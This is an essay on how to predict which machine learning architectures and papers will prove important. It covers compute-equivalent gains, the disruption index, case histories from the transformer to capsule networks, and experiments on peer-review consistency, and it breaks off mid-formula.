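# Predicting which machine learning advances will prove important, and how architectures spread

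## What counts as an architecture and how the importance of an advance is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its best-known results since 2012 have come from neural networks. Researchers publish new network designs every week and very few last, though one, the transformer of 2017, now underlies most large language models. Research funders, model builders and forecasters would like to identify the lasting designs early. To do that, or to judge someone else's attempt, they have to define what is spreading and what "important" means, and both are less settled than they sound.

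### Networks, training and compute

An image or text enters a neural network as numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and the way they connect. It does not include the training data or the training method, although both affect how good the finished model is.

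Training starts from random parameters. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss turns the error into a single number, and an optimizer, which is a rule for updating parameters, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats, often millions of times. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a probability of 1/2 gives about 0.69. Researchers call the average over a large body of raw text the pretraining loss, because training on raw text comes before any tuning for particular uses.

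Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation of six operations per parameter per training token. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Architectures from 2012 to 2026

The convolutional network came to prominence first. It slides one small grid of parameters across the whole image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. In 2012 a deep convolutional network, AlexNet, became the best image classifier of its day. Until then most vision researchers had designed their feature detectors by hand. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of about 19,000 vision papers. The hand-crafted approach fell from 45%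 of them in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while deep convolutional networks rose from nothing to about 79%.

The standard tool for text was the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The best-known kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), uses gates to control what the memory keeps. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a recurrent network cannot process a long text in parallel during training. Attention removes that dependence by letting each position take a weighted mix of information from other positions, however far away, with weights that the network computes from the content. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2015. Two years later, Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence and convolution in "Attention Is All You Need" and called the result the transformer. Its layers alternate attention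 with a small network that treats each position separately. In the language papers that Ustyuzhanin and colleagues classified, recurrent networks peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47%.

A transformer compares every position in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length quadruples the number of comparisons. Two later designs reduce the computation large models need in different ways. In a mixture of experts, each input passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the model uses a small fraction of its parameters at a time. A state-space model returns to processing text step by step with a running summary of fixed size, but its mathematical form allows parallel training. According to IBM's *Hybrid thinking*, an article about the company's own Granite 4.0 models, early state-space models such as Mamba handled very long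 texts but did worse than transformers at tasks such as reasoning from a handful of examples. Hybrid models therefore combine some ordinary attention layers with many layers that need less computation. IBM says this reduces memory use by up to 70%, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses both ideas. Nvidia's *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture Delivering Improved Accuracy* reports that it has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token, because it sends each token to 10 of 512 experts. Every fourth of its 48 layers uses ordinary attention, and the other 36 use linear attention, for which computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a family of models that combines Mamba layers, attention and a mixture of experts, according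 to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 swaps pure Transformers for a Mamba hybrid*. By July 2026 Nvidia's engineers were compressing such hybrids, as *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes. The flow of designs has not slowed. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers ten architectures from January and February alone, all from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters.

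Whether those were ten new architectures depends partly on convention. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compared GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, from 2024 and 2025, and found their structures still very similar. Engineers had replaced the way the model encodes word order, the variant of attention and the non-linear function, but kept the overall structure. A 2019 forecast that most parts of the transformer would change by 2025 would therefore have been fairly accurate, but a forecast that another architecture would replace it would not. Hybrids are harder to classify. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3-Next do not use ordinary attention, so it is unclear whether that model counts for or against a forecast of "the end of the transformer".

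### Four senses of "important"

An advance can be important in at least four senses, and people conflate them. Other papers may cite it. Researchers and companies may adopt it in their own models, with or without citing it. It may be more efficient, reaching the same result with less compute. And it may enable something that couldn't be done before.

Citations are the easiest of these to count but perhaps the hardest to interpret. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, classify each citation by what else the citing paper cites. If the cited work appears mainly alongside later papers that built on it, they count it as a foundation. If it appears without its predecessors or successors, they count it as a reusable part. Their example is the transformer paper, which cites the LSTM as a foundation while discussing its many extensions. It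 briefly cites layer normalization, a method that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, as a part. The transformer used layer normalization and replaced the LSTM, but a raw citation count credits each with one citation.

For efficiency there is a proper unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain as a "common currency" for improvements of different kinds: how much additional training compute would raise performance by the same amount. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain of the transformer from 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent. They fitted a formula that predicts loss from a model's parameters, data and date, compared the predicted loss of a transformer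 with that of a non-transformer of the same size, and worked out what reduction in parameters and data would match the difference. The median answer was 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. (Such a figure also depends strongly on the amount of compute at which one measures it, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues.)

Measuring the transformer by its efficiency gives a different answer from measuring it by what it enabled. Its 7.2-fold efficiency gain equals nearly two years of the field's ordinary algorithmic progress, or about a fifth of all the gains from algorithms over nine years, which is large but not revolutionary. Yet Ho and colleagues also attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to the growth of compute, which rose about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023. They concede that their figure may understate the transformer's importance if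 it also gave developers a convenient way to use that compute. If so, some unknown share of the million-fold growth should also be credited to the transformer. A comparison at equal compute cannot measure that share, because it leaves out the compute that nobody would have used on the older network. In 2017, one forecaster could have predicted a sevenfold saving in compute and another a decade of ever larger language models, and both could have been right while disagreeing completely about the paper's importance.

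### The disruption index

A citation count also fails to separate a paper that replaces earlier work from one that extends it. Funk and Owen-Smith devised the disruption index, or CD index, in 2017 to draw that line, originally for patents. One takes a paper and divides the later literature into three groups: nf papers cite it and none of its references, nb papers cite it together with at least one of its references, and nk papers cite at least one of the references but not the paper itself. Then

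D = (nf − nb) / (nf + nb + nk)

which runs from −1 (later authors always cite the paper with its predecessors) to +1 (they cite it and forget the predecessors).

Suppose 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and something from its reference list, and 60 cite only work from that list. D is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.20. Now suppose the new paper's reference list also included a famous textbook. Another 900 papers cite the textbook but not the new paper, and 15 of the original 30 also cite the textbook. The counts become 15, 25 and 960, and D drops to −10/1000, or −0.01, so the paper goes from disruptive to slightly the opposite even though its substance hasn't changed.

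Real papers behave much like this. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) analysed 47 million publications and found that the average index falls steeply as reference lists lengthen, turns negative at about 11 references and settles near zero beyond about 30. The same pattern appeared in randomly rewired citation networks, which contain no disruption to measure. Reference lists have grown for decades. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, and argues that this growth pushes the index towards zero whatever happens to innovation. Old database records often lack their references, and a record with no references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A single highly cited reference can also distort the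 score. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) discusses this bias and several attempts to correct it.

Many studies count only the citations from a paper's first five years, so that older and recent papers have the same time to collect them. This delays the measurement. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues point out that nobody could compute the five-year index for the transformer paper of mid-2017 before mid-2022, by which time the recurrent network had almost disappeared from the literature. The attention paper by Bahdanau and colleagues scored only +0.10, and BERT, a very widely used transformer of 2018, scored −0.06. Whether the transformer paper itself has a usable score depends on the records used. It has none in OpenAlex, an open database of publications that holds its record in fragments, but *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*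 (2024) ranks it third among AI papers on citations and disruption combined.

The length of the citation window can reverse a finding. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports that large teams look more disruptive than small ones over five years but less disruptive beyond ten. Huang and Xie equalized the length of the reference lists and found large teams more disruptive at every window.

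Lin and colleagues defend the index by arguing that critics expect the wrong thing of it. They say it mostly measures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA (which scores 0.96) displaced a rival model by Pauling and Corey. Only about 1% of papers attract more citations than their most-cited reference, which explains why nearly all scores are close to zero. In a survey of 20 scholars, the papers that respondents nominated as disruptive averaged 0.21, enough for the top 1%. This account of the index seems reasonable, although 20 scholars is a small sample. It also limits the index's use for machine learning, where a component can go into every later model without displacing the most-cited reference of the paper that introduced it.

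The index has mostly done poorly in tests against known successes. Performance is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen important paper outranks a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Huang and Xie obtained 0.55 on computer science papers that later won Test of Time awards. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) obtained 0.60 for picking out the most-cited 2% of 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The index existed for only 35% of those papers and its values bunched near 0 and 1, partly because the study counted only citations between ICLR papers, which left few links to work from. Huang and Xie's remedy, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, raises the Test of Time figure to 0.94. But it uses every citation up to the present, and since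 a heavily cited paper easily outweighs any single reference, some of the improvement may simply reflect citation counts. Neither version can help someone judge a paper in the month it appears.

### How few papers matter, and whether anyone can tell in advance

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, showed in 2022 how unevenly citations are distributed. Among 5,155 papers from 2016 at twelve conferences, the top 1%, about fifty papers, received 52.7% of the citations, and the bottom half received 2.8%. The paper that introduced the Adam optimizer received 11.6%. Adam first circulated in 2014, so its inclusion in the 2016 sample looks like a quirk of the database, but without it the rest of the top 1% would still have about 46% of the remaining citations. Because Adam is a training method, a forecast about architectures would not cover the most-cited advance in the sample.

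This skew makes pessimistic predictions easy to get right. A critic who predicts that each new paper will miss the top 1% will be right 99 times in 100 without exercising any judgement.

Hendrycks and Woodside connect the skew with how the field works. They describe deep learning as closer to engineering than to theory. Researchers try many plausible ideas, measure them on a shared benchmark and keep the few that help, often without being able to explain why they help. A paper that substantially advances a given problem appears every six months to three years. Occasionally a new method replaces most of what came before, as AlexNet did in vision and BERT did in language. Early success, some of it luck, brings a researcher better students, more compute and more readers, so later citations partly reflect the researcher's standing.

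They conclude, particularly from the weaknesses of peer review, that nobody can reliably judge a new approach just by thinking about it, and that the field needs the test of time as its filter. They do not hold to this strong position quite strictly. They think running an experiment is nearly always faster than reasoning about its outcome, which leaves room for a small test to replace some of the waiting. For projects without results, they recommend deferring to the researcher's track record, and they report a correlation of 0.55 between the citations (on a logarithmic scale) that researchers earned for their papers of 2016–2017 and for those of 2018–2020. Future impact is therefore partly predictable early on, even if the prediction rests more on the researcher, or the researcher's resources, than on the idea. The position would be wrong if reviewers, experts or language models had identified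 the lasting papers at the time from the text alone. It would need softening if they could not, but a modest, well-controlled experiment could have identified those papers.

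## What was said at the time about advances that mattered and advances that faded

NeurIPS (2017), then called NIPS, accepted the transformer paper and published all three of its reviews. The most favorable reviewer had spent a long time reimplementing the model in code, so even this correct judgment doesn't quite prove that reading a paper is enough to recognize its importance. The reviews are a better guide to what people believed at the time than their later recollections.

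### The transformer's three reviews

Reviewer 1 called the paper a "clear accept" and "already the talk of the community". Attention could replace recurrent networks entirely in sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another, as in translation. That removed a serial bottleneck in training. So much language research relied on these models that Reviewer 1 expected a major improvement in them to affect the field "almost instantly".

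The other two reviews were favourable but calmer. Reviewer 2 liked the shorter training time and a gain of about one point in BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. But the reviewer objected that the authors had not properly defined multi-head attention, and had not used long sentences to test their argument that the model should relate distant words easily. Reviewer 3 wrote a few lines, found the paper easy to follow and hoped for a more in-depth version.

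The reviewers disagreed about novelty. Reviewer 1 thought none of the underlying techniques was "strikingly novel" and credited their combination and the details that made it work. Reviewer 2 called the architecture "entirely novel". A forecaster judging the paper by its novelty would have got opposite answers from these two reviews about the most consequential architecture paper of the decade.

Some web pages now describe "Attention Is All You Need" as an ICLR submission with mixed scores. The published reviews are headed NIPS 2017, with the number 3058, and include no scores. Niki Parmar, a co-author, remembers one extremely positive review, one positive and one lukewarm, which fits the text of the reviews.

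Opinion outside the conference varied more. Mat Kelcey, a colleague at Google, told one of the authors he wasn't sure the idea would work. Air Street Press, an investment firm's blog, reviewed the paper's first discussion on the forum Hacker News and found mostly interest or admiration. Some commenters didn't understand the paper, and others expected it to be out of date within months. One asked what it could do for capsule networks, which were attracting a lot of excitement that year.

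Contemporaries saw the transformer's value but not how widely it would apply. The reviewers wrote about translation, parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and language processing generally. None of them mentioned images, or a single model that could do many tasks without being built for each. The authors planned to try images, audio and video, but they disagreed about how much the transformer could do. Around the time of publication, Noam Shazeer, one of the eight authors, proposed that Google drop its search index and train a huge transformer instead. His co-author Łukasz Kaiser thought the idea ridiculous.

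It would be harsh to call this a failure of the reviewers' judgement. The largest model in the paper had about 213 million parameters and trained for three and a half days on eight chips. In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT showed that a transformer pretrained on raw text could be adapted to many tasks. In 2020, GPT-3, which had roughly 800 times as many parameters as the 2017 model, performed new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. A reviewer in 2017 could have reasoned that removing the bottleneck would allow much larger models and, more boldly, that these would have broader abilities, but without those later experiments this would have been a guess.

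### Word2vec and the story of its rejection

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, January 2013) proposed two simple networks for turning words into vectors, or lists of numbers. One, skip-gram, learns to predict the words around a given word, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the difference between the vectors for "Czech" and "koruna" is close to the difference between those for "Japan" and "yen". The paper claimed to produce good vectors with much less computation than earlier neural methods. The methods became known as word2vec.

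The first ICLR conference, in 2013, moved the word2vec paper to its workshop, where Mikolov and colleagues presented it as a poster. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview* counts 67 submissions, of which the conference accepted 23, moved 32 to the workshop and turned away 12. People usually tell this as a story of reviewers who failed to see the paper's importance. Mikolov recalls it as a rejection in remarks published by CIIRC, a research institute in Prague, and says it made him think about how hard it is for reviewers to predict impact.

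CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution* is even less accurate. It reports "strong reject" ratings without quoting a review, and says the same paper won the Test of Time award at NeurIPS in 2023. The Decoder's *NeurIPS 2023* (2023) records that the award went to a second word2vec paper, which NIPS had accepted in 2013. That second paper had more than 40,000 citations by the time of the award.

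NeurIPS has also published the reviews of that second paper, which made skip-gram faster and extended it to phrases. One reviewer called it a good paper and thought the speed-up alone justified it. Another found the improvements "somewhat ad-hoc". The third did not consider them significantly original, but recommended acceptance and was impressed that adding and subtracting word vectors gave meaningful results.

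Two of the reviewers objected to the same table, which compared the new vectors with older ones even though the new ones had been trained on up to 30 times as much text. They argued that any claim that skip-gram learned *better* vectors required the same training data for every method. The authors replied that they had not meant to claim this. They said their method was so much faster that one could train it on far more text, so anyone who just wanted the best available vectors should choose it.

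The reviewers wanted to know which method learned more from a given set of data, while the authors wanted to know what results a user could get in practice. Both questions were reasonable, and the same disagreement recurs throughout this field, but the authors' question was more useful for predicting adoption.

Speed can't fully explain word2vec's success. At the same conference, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu presented a rival method that, according to a reviewer's summary on the NeurIPS site, beat the earlier results of Mikolov's group with a quarter of the data and about a tenth of the computing time. It never became the standard tool. The computational linguist Kenneth Church later said that word2vec was neither the first method of its kind nor the best, and attributed its success to its simplicity and to code that anyone could download and use in their next paper.

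Word2vec spread within months, but its dominance was fairly short. It gives each word one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a river's edge or a lender. From 2018, it was replaced in much research by BERT and similar models, which compute a different vector for each context.

One of its predecessors took longer to catch on. In 2008, Collobert and Weston trained a single deep network for several language tasks, learning word vectors in the process. Their paper won a Test of Time award ten years later, when they worked at Facebook. Facebook (2018) said the ideas had taken several years to become mainstream because the work was so different from what language researchers were doing.

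### The LSTM and diffusion models: sixteen years and five

The LSTM was designed to solve a problem that Sepp Hochreiter had analysed in his 1991 diploma thesis. A recurrent network learns by passing an error signal back through every step of the sequence, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, a hundred steps leave about 0.003% of the signal, too little to learn from. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the network a memory cell whose connection to itself has a fixed weight of 1, so the signal passes through unchanged. They also added gates to control what enters and leaves the cell. They published the design in 1997 and claimed that it could learn to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

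The LSTM's inventors say that NIPS rejected an early version in 1995, but the conference accepted one the next year. That 1996 paper also showed that randomly guessing the weights solved several benchmark problems in the literature faster than competing algorithms did. The LSTM passed harder tests, but these were artificial too, and a sceptic could reasonably have questioned its practical use.

The LSTM took about sixteen years to prove important, and its design changed in that time. Around 2000, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added a gate that lets the cell forget. In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues found a way to train recurrent networks on speech or handwriting without marking where each sound or letter begins. Their networks won handwriting competitions in 2009, probably the first good public evidence that the method worked outside the laboratory. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton used graphics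 processors to set a record on a standard speech test in 2013, and LSTMs succeeded at translation in 2014. The LSTM led for only a few years before the transformer displaced it.

Diffusion models had a shorter wait. They are a way of training and using a network, and the network inside can have various architectures. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues introduced them at the ICML conference in 2015, borrowing from the physics of gases. One takes an image x₀ and adds random noise ε in many small steps until nothing recognizable remains. The image at step t is

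x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network learns to undo the steps, and to generate a new image one starts with pure noise and runs the network backwards through all of them.

The 2015 paper presented its model as both flexible and mathematically tractable, meaning that researchers could train it stably and estimate the probability it assigns to an image. Its images were not the best, and the paper did not claim they were. Most researchers who wanted realistic images worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced a year earlier, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

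In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon got good images from a closely related method. The following year Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel noted that nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples, and then showed it. They used a stronger network and a simpler loss, which asks the network to look at the noisy image and predict the noise:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

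On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their images matched or beat the best GANs on the usual measure of realism.

Diffusion models were still slow. Song, Meng and Ermon reported in 2020 that one needed about 20 hours to generate 50,000 tiny images on a single graphics card, while a GAN needed less than a minute. This was a poor reason to dismiss diffusion models, because the same researchers and others soon cut the number of steps drastically. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol of OpenAI beat GANs on larger and more varied images, and in 2022 diffusion models reached the public in products such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) still named the founding GAN paper as one of two winners.

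Sceptics in 2015 could hardly have known from that paper's samples that they were wrong, but by 2019 they could have learned it from public work. It was reasonable to stop following the idea in 2016, though that judgement later became outdated.

### Capsule networks

Capsule networks, by contrast, drew enormous attention at first but were little used later. They came from Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of AlexNet, whose record in neural networks was as good as anyone's. Deferring to a researcher's track record, as Hendrycks and Woodside recommend for projects without results, would have led to the wrong prediction here.

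Convolutional networks are good at detecting that an eye, a nose and a mouth are present, but historically they were poor at checking whether the parts are arranged correctly. To address this, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, replaced single neurons with small groups of neurons called capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and whose direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt.

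Capsules at one level then vote on what the next level should contain. A capsule i that has found a nose multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of a face capsule j. A mouth capsule makes its own prediction. If the two roughly agree, there is probably a face, and the network strengthens both connections; if they disagree, it weakens them. The procedure, called dynamic routing, goes as follows:

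1. Every lower capsule i divides its output among the higher capsules, equally at first, with shares c_ij that add up to 1.
2. Each higher capsule j adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by those shares, to get a vector s_j.
3. A "squashing" function keeps the direction of s_j but shrinks its length to |s_j|²/(1 + |s_j|²), so a length of 3 becomes 0.9 and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01.
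4. The network compares each prediction with the result and raises the share c_ij where they point the same way. Then it returns to step 2, usually for three rounds in all.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network misclassified only 0.25% of test images. It also separated overlapping digits well and classified stretched or rotated digits more accurately than a comparable convolutional network.

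The three reviews, also on the NeurIPS (2017) site, were more mixed than the publicity. One reviewer wrote twice that the idea could really take off, and urged the authors to release their code. The second noted that results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were not close to the best, and asked whether recent very deep networks with residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers) might already capture the same routing implicitly. The third called MNIST a very limited test, since many methods already did nearly perfectly on it and its images lack the clutter of natural ones, and said that evidence of the same robustness on CIFAR-10 would change their vote.

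The submitted version of the paper reported an error rate of 15.7% on CIFAR-10. The published version reported 10.6% from seven networks combined, when the best convolutional networks were below 4%.

In November 2017, The Morning Paper's *Dynamic routing between capsules* put Hinton's capsules first among three recent sources of "big excitement", ahead of a Go program that learned by playing itself and a new theory of why deep networks work. Air Street Press recalls headlines that called capsules "potentially revolutionary" and an "amazing breakthrough".

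The MNIST network has 1,152 lower capsules and 10 higher ones, one per digit. Every lower capsule makes a prediction for every higher one, so there are 11,520 predictions per image. Each prediction needs its own 8-by-16 matrix, which adds up to about 1.5 million parameters. With 1,000 classes, as in the standard ImageNet test, the same layer would need 1.15 million predictions per image and 147 million parameters. Routing then goes over all the predictions several times.

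Air Street Press adds that capsule networks were sensitive to their initial settings and that people who tried them had to start from scratch, whereas convolutional networks came with well-tuned software and trained models to build on. Convolutional networks also improved. Training them on many shifted and rotated copies of each image gave them much of the robustness that capsules were meant to provide, and larger models trained on more data became good enough at spatial relations. This account comes from an investor's blog and includes no measurements, but later experiments are consistent with it. In 2019 Paik, Kwak and Kim found that the routing algorithms of the time often did worse than assigning the connection strengths uniformly or at random. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Hu tested the design's components separately and found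 that dynamic routing harmed robustness. A plain convolutional network did better once they added a few of the other components.

So the second reviewer's question of 2017 was the right one, and a couple of experiments could have begun to answer it that year. Although the paper was not widely adopted, its citations have not faded. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026), an automated ranking, puts it 14th among the papers of that conference.

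### Neural ODEs

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, by Chen, Rubanova, Bettencourt and Duvenaud, won one of the four best-paper awards at NeurIPS in 2018. Expert judges chose it, so press enthusiasm does not explain its recognition, though it might explain the attention capsules received.

A residual network updates its internal state h layer by layer, with h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, θ_t), where θ_t stands for that layer's parameters. The authors imagined the layers becoming infinitely many and infinitely thin. The update turns into a differential equation,

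dh/dt = f(h(t), t, θ)

and a standard numerical solver computes the output, taking more steps for difficult inputs and fewer for easy ones. Because one can solve the equation backwards, training does not have to store the state at every layer, so the memory it needs stays constant however deep the network is in effect. On MNIST the method matched a small residual network (0.42% error against 0.41%) with about a third of the parameters.

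Neural ODEs were not widely adopted as a replacement for ordinary layers. The solver tends to need more and more steps as training goes on, which makes the method slow. Dupont, Doucet and Teh pointed out in 2019 that solution paths of an ODE can't cross, so in one dimension a neural ODE cannot learn to swap 1 and −1. That year David Duvenaud gave a talk titled "Bullshit that I and others have said about Neural ODEs" about his own award-winning paper.

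The method kept a niche in modelling measurements taken at irregular times, such as medical records. The paper also used the equation to turn random noise gradually into data, and image-generation researchers later adopted that formulation. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, follows a path from noise to image defined by a differential equation of this sort. Its network is a transformer, though, so the mathematics spread without the proposed architecture. Whether the 2018 judges overvalued the paper depends on whether they meant to reward the mathematics or the architecture.

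### Sutskever on his paper of 2014

The other Test of Time winner that Belgrave and colleagues announced in 2024 was "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. It used one LSTM to read an English sentence into a vector and another to write the French translation from that vector, and it beat a conventional translation system. In his acceptance talk, Sutskever went back over his conference slides from 2014. This made the talk an unusually good retrospective, because the audience could see what he had said at the time and did not have to trust his memory.

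He thought three claims on the slides had held up. One was that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. He had argued that biological neurons are slow, so a fast human judgement can involve only a few steps in sequence. Another was that a network that predicts the next token well enough has captured the whole distribution of possible texts, an idea that is now the basis of every large language model. The third, on his closing slide, was that a very big network trained on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed.

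The network's architecture and the method of splitting it across chips had not lasted. He joked that the LSTM was what poor researchers used before transformers. The team had also trained the network in parallel by putting each layer on a different chip. This made training about three and a half times faster on eight chips, but he no longer thought it was wise.

In 2014, Sutskever was right about the direction of the field but wrong about the architecture that would take it there. His claim about size was also risky. Andrew Ng, who had taught or supervised several of the winners, recalls in *Focus on the future, learn from the past*, a letter of December 2024, that scaling up deep learning had been controversial fifteen years before. The talk should still be treated with some caution as evidence, because the conference invited Sutskever to look back after his bet had succeeded and did not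 invite people who had been equally certain about ideas that failed.

### Sorting the cases

Contemporaries valued the transformer, word2vec and the 2014 translation paper too narrowly. The LSTM and diffusion models came closest to being ignored, though both got into good venues within about two years of their first submission. Almost everyone overvalued capsule networks as an architecture, except two of their reviewers. Neural ODEs were also overvalued, with the reservation about image generation.

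Whether an advance seems to have mattered or faded depends on the date. In 2005 a fair-minded observer would have said that the LSTM had faded, and in 2018 would have said the same of diffusion models. Capsule networks are only nine years old, but there is less reason to expect a similar revival. Many groups tried them and found that the central mechanism did not help, whereas hardly anyone had tried the early LSTM on large real problems. When an idea has few users, it therefore matters whether it has failed good tests or has not yet been tested well.

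In several cases, the decisive change was also something from outside the original paper, such as faster chips, larger datasets, a different loss or a forget gate. That limits how much anyone could have predicted at the start, and it suggests that forecasters should identify what is holding a dormant idea back and what would remove that obstacle.

### Hindsight and survivorship

People who know how something turned out struggle to judge what they would have thought beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told one of four possible outcomes rated it as more likely than readers who were told none, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the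 chances of various events. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

Explanations of success in machine learning are also prone to hindsight. Air Street Press argues that the transformer won because it solved a problem that more compute could not fix, while capsules addressed one that scale took care of. That is plausible, but the blog made the argument after the outcome was known. The original reviews show that people held two parts of this explanation at the time. Reviewer 1 mentioned the serial bottleneck in 2017, and a capsule reviewer suspected that deeper ordinary networks would suffice. Nobody in either set of reviews said that the transformer would become a general-purpose technology, so an explanation that makes this look obvious relies on hindsight.

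Survivorship bias also affects which stories people tell. They retell the rejections of papers that later became famous, but not the far more numerous rejections of papers that everyone then forgot. A respondent in a survey published by ICML (2012) wrote that really novel papers are "almost always rejected" and offered examples from personal experience. CSPaper likewise cites word2vec and then describes a history "full of rejected papers" that changed the field. Both may be drawing on real cases, but neither reports how many novel papers reviewers accepted or how many bad ones they kept out.

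A list of thirty famous rejections can't show whether reviewers are skilled at recognizing important papers. Suppose a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, and 10 of the 1,000 will turn out to be important. Skilled reviewers accept 8 of those 10, while reviewers who choose at random accept 2 or 3. Over twenty such conferences, the skilled reviewers still reject 40 important papers and the random ones reject about 150, so either group could produce the list. Yet the difference in skill is large. A paper that skilled reviewers accept has a 3.2% chance of being important, compared with less than 0.3% for one they reject. With random selection, the chance is 1% for both accepted and rejected papers.

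The surviving documents are a selective sample. In 2013 and 2017 NIPS published reviews only for the papers it accepted, so readers can't use those reviews to check whether its rejections were justified. Calculating how often reviewers are wrong requires their scores for every submission and a record of what later happened to the papers they rejected.

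## Whether peer review picks out the papers that later matter

Some conferences have kept the records needed to check their reviewers' judgments. ICLR publishes the scores and decision for every submission, including those it rejects, on the website OpenReview. NeurIPS keeps most of its rejections private, but the two chairs of its 2014 conference had the scores and re-examined them seven years later. The first question is whether reviewers agree with each other, because a score that depends heavily on who gave it can't predict much.

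### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran as chairs in 2014. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees with separate reviewers, and 166 papers completed both reviews. Both committees accepted 22 of these papers and rejected 101, and the committees disagreed on the other 43. One committee accepted 43 papers in total and the other 44, so each accepted only about half of the papers the other chose.

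The two committees did better than chance, disagreeing on 26% of the papers and sharing half of their choices. If each had picked a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% and shared a quarter of their choices. With so few accepted papers, however, the true overlap could lie anywhere between 38% and 64%. Rejections were more stable, as the other committee would have accepted about one rejected paper in six.

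Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers at NeurIPS 2021. Submissions had grown more than fivefold, yet the two committees agreed about as often as before. They disagreed on 23% of the papers, and each again rejected about half of what the other accepted. They agreed far less about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or "spotlights", which mark the papers a conference rates most highly, and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. A forecaster who treats selection for a talk as a sign of lasting importance is therefore relying on a choice that a second committee would probably not make.

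Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement of 2014 to the individual scores, which they split into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

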